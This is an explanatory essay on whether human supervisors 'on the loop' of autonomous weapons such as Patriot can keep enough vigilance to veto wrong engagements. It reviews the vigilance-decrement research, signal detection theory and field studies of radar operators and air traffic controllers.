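# Whether vigilance limits undermine human-on-the-loop oversight of autonomous weapons

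## What does a human "on the loop" of an autonomous weapon do?

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have used such weapons since at least the 1980s, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. A soldier or sailor usually watches the weapon from a console and can stop it from attacking the wrong target. This person is the human "on the loop", and governments and commanders often point to them when asked whether a human still controls the weapon. Most of the job is waiting, and psychologists have argued for decades that people are bad at waiting for rare events. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers disagree about whether this undermines human oversight of the weapon.

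### In, on and off the loop

A human *on* the loop supervises a weapon that attacks targets by itself unless that person stops it. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an engagement, the military word for an attack on a particular target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises the engagement. With a human *off* the loop, nobody is supervising the weapon at the time.

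These terms are informal. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses the categories semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. Analysts match these categories to the loop terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) does this, using "out of the loop" to mean "off the loop". The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that their operators can override.

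The American Patriot air defence system can operate under either of the two supervised arrangements. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and helps prepare the shot, but the system fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. The radar, missiles and crew are the same in both modes, but the effect of inaction differs. If the operator is distracted in semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire, which may be disastrous if the target is a real missile, whereas in automatic mode the computer's choice stands, whether right or wrong.

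The case for automatic mode is that engaging a ballistic missile is, as Hawley writes, too complex and too short of time for a person to take part directly. Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so its computer has more chances to misidentify objects. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

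Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed. The idea came from Thomas Sheridan's work on space flight, where radio delays made it hard for ground controllers to steer a distant craft, so it made sense to leave moment-to-moment decisions to an onboard computer. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied the idea to air defence and reproduced Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level seven, it acts and then informs the operator. In-the-loop control is level five, and on-the-loop control is roughly level six. If the restricted time is too short for any human to use, a level-six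 weapon in effect operates at level seven.

### Which weapons, and how often they fire

The Pentagon's directive suggests where supervised autonomy is routine. It waives special senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, as long as the targets are objects and not people. Missile defence, ship defence guns and many counter-drone systems fit that description. Some loitering munitions, which fly over an area searching for a target to strike, also have a supervised mode.

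An operator's watch differs greatly between these systems. Missile defence batteries fire rarely and in bunches. Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements by Patriot in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ship defence guns, such as the radar-directed Phalanx on American warships, fire at missiles in their last seconds of flight, and a crew can easily finish a deployment without using one against a real threat.

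Counter-drone work, by contrast, can involve frequent engagements. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 involved about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The drones, some 170 a day, were spread across a large country, and people often aim and fire the defences themselves, but a post on a busy route could expect to engage night after night. The same equipment at a base in peacetime might go unused for months.

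A loitering munition's flight is expected to end in an attack, so engagements are frequent relative to the hours spent watching. It is less clear how many of these weapons have a human on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, which can reportedly find and attack targets with its radio link jammed, leave the human out of the loop, because operators cannot veto an attack by a munition they cannot reach.

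The frequency of engagements is only half of what matters, though. The supervisor has to catch *wrong* engagements, which are rare everywhere if the weapon works well. The crew of a quiet missile battery waits weeks for anything to happen, while the crew of a busy counter-drone post has plenty to watch but may still see hundreds of correct engagements before a wrong one.

### An ordinary watch

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators about the work. In a three-person Patriot control station, a communications operator runs the network, while a tactical control officer and an assistant deal with the automation. The two watch the tracks, which are the radar's running records of each object in the air, and check how the computer has identified each one. They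 also clear faults, send reports, process orders from the battalion post that coordinates several stations, and remember which mode the system is in. The officer's first responsibility is to protect friendly aircraft. Crew members cover for one another, so one person may manage the system's settings and control its fire at the same time. In a theatre of operations, crews typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, but they seldom train for nearly that long.

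The crew has plenty of small tasks but rarely faces the one decision that the post exists for. In 2004, after Patriot units had shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, wrote to the Army's researchers. Hawley reports that Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, heard much the same from an expert on command centres, who added that it is difficult to make sense of the situation at that moment, however good the display.

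### The steps of a veto

A veto here means a supervisor stopping an engagement the machine has begun or is about to begin. Suppose a friendly jet is flying back to base with a faulty identification transponder, and the computer labels it an incoming missile. To save the jet, the supervisor has to do five things in order.

1. Attend: be awake, at the console and looking at the right part of the picture.
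2. Notice that something about this track is off. Perhaps it is too slow, or nobody has reported a launch.
3. Understand what is off: that this is an aircraft under the wrong label, and not a missile behaving oddly.
4. Decide to overrule the machine, knowing that if the machine is right the missile may hit the base.
5. Stop the weapon, with the correct control and before it is too late.

If the supervisor fails at any one of the five steps, the jet is lost. A hypothetical supervisor who completes each step 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, would veto a wrong engagement 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If the first two steps always succeeded, the figure would rise to 0.9³, or about 73%, and more than a quarter of wrong engagements would still go through.

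Only the first two steps are strictly matters of vigilance. The third depends on training, the display and how well the supervisor knows the machine. The fourth depends on confidence and on what superiors expect, and the fifth depends partly on hardware. A Patriot operator, for example, can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can recall rounds already fired from a gun. All the steps after the first must also fit within the time budget, which runs from the first sign of a wrong engagement to the last moment anyone can stop it.

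Patriot soldiers seem to worry most about the third step. Drzymala and colleagues had them sort cards to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, and trouble putting critical information together came second. The ranking suggests that an alert crew can still fail, but it doesn't show how important these soldiers consider lapses of attention, because loss of vigilance was not one of the eight problems.

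### Terms for what goes wrong

The job demands *vigilance* from the operator, which means staying ready over a long period to detect rare and unpredictable events. *Underload* is a fault in the job that leaves the operator with too little to do to stay engaged. Drawing on older attention research, Hawley and colleagues estimate that even highly motivated operators can keep an effective visual watch for only about half an hour when little is happening. Designers sometimes have operators keep a log to hold their attention, but according to the same paper, operators can make the entries without attending to what they mean.

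*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often because it has been reliable. A complacent supervisor need not be bored, but may be busy with a fault or a radio call and never look at the jet, having learned to trust the system to handle the tracks. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A supervisor with this bias looks at the jet, reads the word "missile" beside it and inquires no further. Complacency therefore interferes mostly with the first two steps, and automation bias with the third and fourth.

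*Situation awareness* is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next, which are the three levels of the standard account that Puscas sets out. With the jet, a supervisor would see a track on a certain course and speed, recognise it as one of ours, and expect it to land in a few minutes. A supervisor can lack this knowledge for reasons other than inattention, such as a poor briefing before the watch.

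In practice, one failing leads to another. The more experienced soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed linked fading vigilance on long stints to a growing readiness to accept the machine's reports. The distinctions still matter when someone proposes a remedy, because a tired supervisor has a different problem from one with a bad display.

### What is in question

People disagree about whether the veto works often enough to justify how much armed forces and governments rely on it for safety and legal purposes. Nobody in this debate claims that supervisors never lose attention.

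How often a supervisor must catch the weapon's errors depends on what other controls are in place. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, describes three kinds of control over these weapons: supervision with the power to intervene, limits on the weapon itself (what it may attack, where and for how long), and control of its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. If a ship's gun can fire only at objects moving at missile speed over an empty sea, a dozing supervisor does little harm. If a similar weapon operates beside a civilian air corridor, the supervisor's veto may be all that protects an airliner from a software error. The person who switched the weapon on cannot make up for a missed veto because, as Boulanin and colleagues stress, that person does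 not know the specific target, or when or where the force will fall.

Vetoes can also be wrong. A supervisor who stopped every engagement would keep the weapon from hitting friendly aircraft but leave the base undefended, and Hawley warns of operators who trust the automation too little to let it handle a mass attack. To be useful, a supervisor has to stop the bad engagements and allow the good ones. In the legal debate, some states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over every use of force. That standard is disputed, but a supervisor who could not in practice have intervened would struggle to meet it.

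## How does attention decline during long, quiet monitoring?

Before supervisors can veto a weapon's action, they have to be looking at the display and notice that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied these two steps since the Second World War. They usually find that people watching for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement, and that most of it comes in the first half hour. Psychologists still dispute its cause. The cause matters for weapons oversight because a supervisor who no longer sees errors needs different help from one who sees them but has grown reluctant to act.

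### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircraft hunted German submarines by radar. Noyes writes in a history of the field that the radar operators worked eight-hour shifts and missed a large number of targets after a fairly short time on duty. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the research, he examined the operators' working conditions and then copied them in a laboratory.

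Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, reduced the radar screen to a single moving hand. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved one step a second around a plain white surface. The observer had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev counts 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. By either count, no more than 1% of the movements were skips. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a rest in between.

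Misses rose sharply after the first half hour and stayed high. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reproduces three curves from different laboratories that show the typical size of the loss. Signals came about 30 times an hour, and the observers knew where to look. In the best of the three, misses rose from about 15% to 25%. In the other two, they rose from around 30% to nearly half, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

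Mackworth also had some observers watch the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after the only call, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Other observers had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They were told to be on high alert and expect more signals there, but this briefing made no difference. The result casts doubt on whether a commander can keep a crew alert by telling it beforehand that the next hour will be dangerous.

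Observers also slow down. McCormack reported in 1958 that responses took longer and longer over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, in an experiment cited by Klein and Feltmate. Any such delay would leave a weapons supervisor less time to intervene.

The size of the decline depends a good deal on the experiment. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a study for the US Navy, plotted the results of 37 experiments together. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger with moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. He was scathing about the evidence because most observers had hardly practised and few experimenters had recorded how well a fresh observer could detect the signal. He concluded that the shape of the decline was "more presumed than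 established".

Later work has confirmed that attention generally falls steeply at first and then more slowly, but mainly as a group average. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites Parasuraman and Jiang's 2012 finding that individual observers rarely follow the group's curve, so half an hour is a poor guide to when a particular supervisor will start missing things. Newer tasks can produce a decline within three minutes, and Shalev regards it as an open question whether this is the same phenomenon as a decline over an hour. A Patriot crew's shift lasts far longer than either kind of experiment.

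### What makes the decline steeper

*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, reports that wartime radar operators' performance declined most when the signal was brief, faint, improbable or simple. *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (Helton and Warm, 2008) confirmed experimentally that how much a signal stands out affects the rate of decline as well as the overall level of detection. Lost sleep and inexperience worsen the decline. Gawron reports that it was much greater in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the novices seemed keener.

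A friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile fits this list only in part. It is improbable, but its symbol is as bright as any other and stays on the screen as long as the jet is in view. The difference between its track and a real missile's may be faint, though. The complexity of an air defence display should help, because Teichner noted that displays with several kinds of target and a busy background tend to produce less decline than a bare clock face. A quiet night at a missile battery, with an almost empty screen, is closer to Mackworth's laboratory than a busy night is.

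### Seeing less and reporting less

A supervisor who catches fewer errors in the second hour than in the first may be finding them harder to see, or may want more proof before reporting one. A count of detections can't distinguish these explanations, so psychologists use signal detection theory.

On this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies between events, so signals form one bell curve along a scale of evidence and non-signals form another that overlaps it. The observer picks a point on the scale, called the response criterion, and reports everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

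For a weapons supervisor the signal is a wrong engagement. A *hit* is a veto of a wrong engagement, and a *miss* lets one through. A *false alarm* is a veto of a sound engagement. (Leaving a sound engagement alone is a *correct rejection*.) If H is the share of wrong engagements that the supervisor stops and F is the share of sound ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion, c, is zero for an observer with no leaning either way and grows as the observer becomes more reluctant to report.

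Improved sensitivity is easy to mistake for a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate recount an exchange at a 1961 symposium, where the psychologist Donald Broadbent was presenting signal detection theory to vigilance researchers. One of them had found that practice increased correct detections and reduced false ones, and supposed that the observers had adopted a stricter criterion. Broadbent disagreed and explained at the blackboard that a stricter criterion lowers both figures. If correct detections rise while false ones fall, the signal and noise curves have moved apart, which means the observer has become better at telling signals from everything else.

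### Why rare errors get missed even by a fresh observer

Where should the criterion be? The theory has an exact answer for an observer who wants to do the least harm. At any point on the scale, one can ask how many times likelier that evidence would be if the engagement were wrong than if it were sound. The observer should veto when this ratio exceeds a value called β:

β = (probability of no error ÷ probability of error) × (cost of a wrong veto ÷ cost of a missed error)

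Gawron gives a fuller version that also credits each correct decision with a value, here set to zero.

A supervisor with a d′ of 2 would judge 84% of engagements correctly if half were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If only one engagement in 1,000 is wrong and the mistakes are still equally bad, the optimal β is 999, so the supervisor should intervene only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a wrong engagement as from a sound one. Such evidence is so rare that a supervisor who applied this threshold perfectly would catch only 0.7% of the wrong engagements, and intervening more often would do more harm than good.

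Shooting down an airliner may be far worse than holding fire by mistake. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, β falls to about 10. The supervisor then catches 44% of wrong engagements and stops 1.6% of sound ones. Because sound engagements are far more common, in 100,000 engagements the supervisor would stop 44 wrong ones and about 1,570 sound ones, or about 36 wrong vetoes for each right one. For a battery under missile attack, any of those wrong vetoes could let a warhead through.

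| Sensitivity (d′) | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a wrong veto | Best β | Wrong engagements caught | Sound engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 999 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 999 | 21% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |

The supervisor in this calculation is not tired, bored or distracted. The misses come from the rarity of errors and the overlap between the curves, and a second computer checking the first would face the same trade-off. For a given d′, the supervisor can catch more errors only by stopping more sound engagements. Raising d′ from 2 to 3, with a better display or more time to look, lets the supervisor catch more errors while stopping fewer sound engagements.

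The percentages are not forecasts, because the theory behind them rests on disputed assumptions. Gawron reports that Broadbent himself doubted several, including that the curves have the same spread, that people can line up all their evidence on one scale, and that observers are always rational. Teichner refused to use the theory for vigilance experiments at all, partly because it assumes the observer knows how likely a signal is. Supervisors of a weapon don't know its error rate in combat, and probably nobody does. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentages. As long as some sound engagements look like wrong ones, an observer trying to minimise harm has to demand more evidence as errors become rarer, and will miss a larger share of them.

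### The prevalence effect

Real observers behave somewhat like the ideal one. They tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. It is a familiar concern in visual search tasks such as baggage screening, where people look for one object among others.

Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun tested a small search task. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and observers had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. These targets appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the condition. When targets were more common, people found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, which is consistent with a looser criterion for reporting a target. The criterion became stricter during the watch, especially when targets were rare, while sensitivity held steady.

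The rarity of targets may also affect sensitivity. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of grey images that usually lasted 0.8 seconds and responded when one lasted 1.2 seconds. The long images made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. When they were more common, people responded more, but their sensitivity (d′) was also higher.

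Even the rarest condition in these two experiments had 20 times as many targets as the worked example, which had one in 1,000. A rate that low is impractical to test. With a row of discs every two seconds, a target would appear about every 33 minutes, and each person would have to watch for days before an experimenter could measure a miss rate. The claim that a supervisor does even worse at such rates is therefore an extrapolation, though both the theory and the trend support it.

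Observers also have to learn how rare the signals are. Gawron notes that they typically meet many signals in a short time during training and go on watch expecting the same. When fewer signals come, they gradually report fewer. Craig, who analysed 30 published studies in 1978, argued that much of the apparent decline is this adjustment, in which people start out reporting more signals than there are and gradually bring their reports into line. A related idea is the "vicious circle", in which an observer who misses some signals concludes that they are rarer than they are, becomes stricter about what to report, and so misses more.

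This could easily happen to a supervisor who has just trained in a simulator where the machine made an error every few minutes. According to Gawron, trainers can reduce the decline by making signals rare in training too. It is not clear that they should, because a supervisor who requires strong evidence from the first minute before reporting an error may decline less but miss just as many errors.

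### What changes during the watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity as a watch goes on or only become stricter about reporting a signal. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in observers watching for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand.

The false alarm rate can in principle show whether a supervisor catches fewer wrong engagements because of lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter criterion (c), but a small sample may not. The supervisor with a d′ of 2 catches 44% of wrong engagements and stops 1.6% of sound ones. If the catch rate fell to 36% some hours later because d′ had dropped to 1.6 with c unchanged, wrong vetoes would rise to 2.6% of sound engagements, whereas a stricter criterion with d′ unchanged would lower them to 0.9%. Over 200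 sound engagements, the supervisor would make about five wrong vetoes in the first case and two in the second, a difference too small to tell the explanations apart with any confidence.

Laboratory studies have the same problem because observers in most vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. When false alarms are already near zero, only hits have room to drop, and the result can be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

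For some time the field accepted a compromise based on Parasuraman's 1979 experiments and review, which found that observers lost sensitivity only in tasks where events come fast and the signal must be compared with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, only their criterion for reporting a signal changed. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found lost sensitivity in the great majority of them, across many kinds of task. The average loss was 0.73 on a standardised scale, and the median was 0.55.

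Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2016. They had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, names of creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets and similar enough to cause false alarms. Across all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall with time. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, where false alarms were common enough for a drop to show, sensitivity no longer fell and only the shift to a stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to the theory and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature.

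A newer method measures how often people respond to signals of different strengths. It also reveals lapses, when the observer doesn't respond however plain the signal is. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that later studies using the same method found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. But Skinner and colleagues again found both lower sensitivity (d′) and a stricter criterion in their 56 observers.

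Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but that rejecting them all would be unwarranted, which seems right. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal is the best-supported change, since it appears in nearly every kind of task and both sides accept it. Lost sensitivity is most plausible when events come fast, and Parasuraman set that threshold at about one event every 2.5 seconds. A missile battery that engages a few times in a war is far below that rate, although someone scanning rapidly updating tracks might reach it. For most supervisors, then, the likelier changes are a growing reluctance to call an error and more frequent lapses.

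A reluctant supervisor still vetoes a glaringly wrong engagement and lets only the doubtful ones pass, whereas a supervisor whose attention has lapsed misses the glaring error too. If attention lapses a tenth of the time, one error in ten will go unnoticed at first, however good the display is. This matters if the lapse outlasts the time available for a veto.

### Rival explanations of the decline

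The oldest explanation is underload, the idea that attention withdraws from monitoring because the task is dull. In the mind-wandering version, attention moves to the observer's own thoughts. If this is right, a quiet missile battery is the worst post, and a supervisor there would do better with more to do. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites supporting studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task alone than with a second task added, reported more off-task thoughts as time went on, and improved when the task became more engaging.

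Yet people who do these tasks don't describe them as easy. Grier et al. (2003) point to high scores on NASA's standard questionnaire for mental workload. This is some evidence against underload, but it doesn't rule out boredom as the cause, because forcing oneself to watch a dull screen is also hard work. Helton and Warm offer more direct evidence against underload. People who reported afterwards that they had more unrelated thoughts during the task differed in overall performance, but the amount of unrelated thought was not significantly related to how much their performance declined. This suggests that daydreaming makes a supervisor worse overall but doesn't explain why performance falls over time.

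Helton and Warm favour the opposite explanation, depletion, in which watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. If they are right, a supervisor's attention would decline fastest at a post with a hard-to-read display and a constant stream of tracks to judge, and extra duties would worsen the decline. Several experiments have found a steeper decline in harder tasks, and lack of sleep aggravates it. *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics* (Helton, Hollander and colleagues, 2007) cites studies in which blood flow to the brain fell along with detections. However, blood flow follows brain activity, so it would presumably also fall in someone who had stopped trying.

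If attention declines because a resource is depleted, it is hard to explain why Mackworth's telephone call helped. His observers had been watching for an hour, and a single message to try harder sharply improved their detections without giving them any rest. The resource is also poorly defined. Glucose is the obvious candidate, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* mentions reports that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Christie and Schrater proposed in 2015 that the brain keeps a reserve of stored fuel for short bursts and uses it when the reward is large enough. That would account for both findings, but there is still little direct evidence that fuel causes the decline.

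A third possible explanation is opportunity cost. On this theory, attention declines not because a resource runs out but because the mind keeps weighing, mostly without awareness, what it gains from the present task against what it could be doing instead. A screen on which nothing happens comes to seem less and less worth watching. This is the most hopeful theory for weapons oversight because it implies that high stakes should help sustain attention, and lives depend on a supervisor's attention, while nothing comparable is at stake for a student watching a clock. Rewards do help in the laboratory, but one study found only a brief improvement. Mackworth's danger-zone briefing, which should have made watching seem more worthwhile, had no effect. High stakes may not be enough because the mind weighs what watching seems to achieve at the time. After weeks without an error, that may seem very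 little, even to a supervisor who knows the stakes.

Thomson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that attention declines because people lose control of it. They proposed that mental resources stay constant and mind-wandering is the default, so staying on task requires continuous control, which weakens as the watch goes on. A supervisor would then sometimes sit at the console with eyes on the track while thinking about something else, but would recover quickly when interrupted. The lapses that researchers have found with the newer method fit this theory well, and so does the telephone call. But few experiments have tested the theory, and it only sketchily explains why control should weaken. It is also hard to reconcile with Helton and Warm's result, since a shift toward unrelated thoughts is supposed to produce the decline.

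For someone designing a supervisor's job, the underload and depletion explanations conflict most sharply, because underload implies that adding work to a quiet post would help and depletion implies that it would do harm. Both could be right, underload for easy tasks and depletion for hard ones. In one study, people's performance declined on an easy task and a hard one but not on one in between, though a later experiment did not consistently reproduce this. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation is enough and think that several causes often operate at once. That fits a post where a crew sits through six empty hours and then has to judge dozens of tracks in a few minutes, because the same supervisor could be underloaded for most of the night and overloaded at the end.

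## Do the laboratory findings hold for trained military operators?

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were volunteers, many of them students, watching something unimportant for an hour or two. Weapons crews are trained, work with colleagues and have lives at stake, and psychologists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether such people's vigilance declines in the same way. The limited field evidence suggests that trained operators decline less than laboratory volunteers, and sometimes not at all, but that long watches and night watches still slow them down. Hardly any of this evidence concerns events as rare as a wrong engagement, and when events are that rare, crews may well do worse than the volunteers did.

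### The case against the laboratory

Few researchers have checked whether the vigilance decrement occurs at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of the decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four that had looked for it in people doing their real jobs. *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026) searched several databases for studies of particular occupations and found 12, which relied heavily on simulations. Friedhelm Nachreiner had already questioned the validity of vigilance experiments in 1977, and ten years later Robert Mackie asked whether the field was ready to recommend countermeasures.

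*The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) describes an experiment that supported the doubts of Jack Adams, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. Adams's group had people watch a simulated radar display of 6 or 36 symbols for three hours. The participants rarely missed a signal, and their responses slowed by only about a second. Adams and his co-workers concluded that any decline in real monitoring jobs would be too small to matter for most systems. Another critic, Elliott, wrote that close simulations of radar and sonar search had never produced the steep early drop in performance seen in laboratory studies.

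Performance can stay steady over time and still be poor, though. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, describes other experiments by Adams's group in which people watched complex displays for hours with little or no decline but missed many signals throughout. A supervisor could likewise show no vigilance decrement over ten hours and still miss a third of wrong engagements in each hour.

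Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that psychologists partly create the vigilance decrement. He calls it iatrogenic, the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. In a vigilance experiment, somebody else decides what the observer must watch and for how long. People don't normally keep watching something that gives them nothing in return, so the observer sensibly puts in less effort. On this view, performance declines because the observer adapts to a bad task, and whoever designed the task is to blame.

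This is a strong objection to treating the decrement as a fixed limit of the brain, but a much weaker defence of weapons oversight, because missile crews don't choose their watches either. If enforced monitoring causes attention to decline, it should do so in a command post as well as in a laboratory. Hancock himself concludes that designers should stop giving people such work.

Real jobs differ from experiments in ways that ought to help people stay vigilant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that laboratory signals are usually brief and arrive at a pace the experimenter sets, while a radiologist can look at an image for as long as it takes and rest when tired. Training also matters. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described in the National Academies chapter, people practised over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and then performed steadily for the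 whole session. Performance declined only on tasks that still took deliberate effort.

A weapons crew has some of these advantages. A mislabelled jet stays on the screen, the work is varied, and a colleague may notice what one operator misses. But the crew cannot slow the incoming tracks or leave when their attention drops. The kind of practice Fisk and Schneider studied may not help much either, because it works by repeating the same signals hundreds of times, and wrong engagements don't all look alike.

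### Radar operators and air traffic controllers

The oldest of the four real-world studies is a 1944 Royal Air Force report. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, it found that radar operators' detections fell after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. The report is brief, gives little detail of its methods and does not give the number of operators.

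A better study comes from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, whose operators at North Bay, Ontario, watch for aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Pigeau (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, measured how long sixteen of these operators took to notice each new aircraft. According to *Vigilance*, See's (2014) review for Sandia National Laboratories, the researchers added simulated tracks that looked exactly like real ones to the live air picture, so they could measure detection reliably under working conditions.

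Detection times did not rise with time on watch across all shifts combined, but they did rise on the midnight shift, which ran from midnight to seven. Pigeau concluded that a decrement can occur in real work but is weaker than in laboratory studies. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list the study as finding no decrement, while See calls its result entirely consistent with the laboratory findings. Pigeau's reading seems the fairest. With 16 operators, the study could have missed a slight slowing by day. The slowing at night could come from time on watch or from sleepiness, because an operator six hours into the midnight shift is working at six in the morning, when sleepiness does the most harm.

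Air traffic controllers do similar work. In the 1970s researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) foresaw that automation would turn controllers into monitors, and built a simulated radar console to find out how people would cope. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, tested 16 controllers who averaged more than ten years in the field. The controllers watched 16 aircraft at a time for two hours. Twenty times an hour, one aircraft showed an altitude outside the permitted range for up to a minute.

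The controllers spotted these sooner than 16 college students had in an earlier experiment, and missed only two out of 640, while the students missed at least 13. Yet both groups slowed by a similar amount in the final half-hour. Ten years of experience had made the controllers better monitors without preventing this decline. Thackray and Touchstone thought the extra seconds were unimpressive in themselves, but worried that a controller who had become less alert would cope badly with a sudden emergency.

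Half of those controllers had a job similar to that of a human on the loop. They were to correct an altitude only if the computer failed to, and it never failed. They seemed slower to notice problems than the controllers who made every correction themselves, but with eight people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of things to watch also matters. In the 1977 experiment, Thackray and colleagues had 48 students look for an obvious fault, an altitude reading of 999, among 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. On average they found it in 2.5, 3.7 and 7.6 seconds respectively. Over two hours, only the group with 16 aircraft slowed down. Their quickest responses stayed about as quick while their slowest became slower, which suggests occasional lapses rather than a general decline in alertness. The students reported all but one of the 1,920 faults within the minute allowed.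 In a harder experiment by Howell and colleagues, with 32 symbols on the screen, the average response time rose from 8 seconds to 22 in 100 minutes.

So an almost empty missile defence screen may be easier to watch than it sounds, and the decline in vigilance may do the most damage when the screen is crowded. But the students with four aircraft had a fault to find every three minutes, and no missile crew has one that often.

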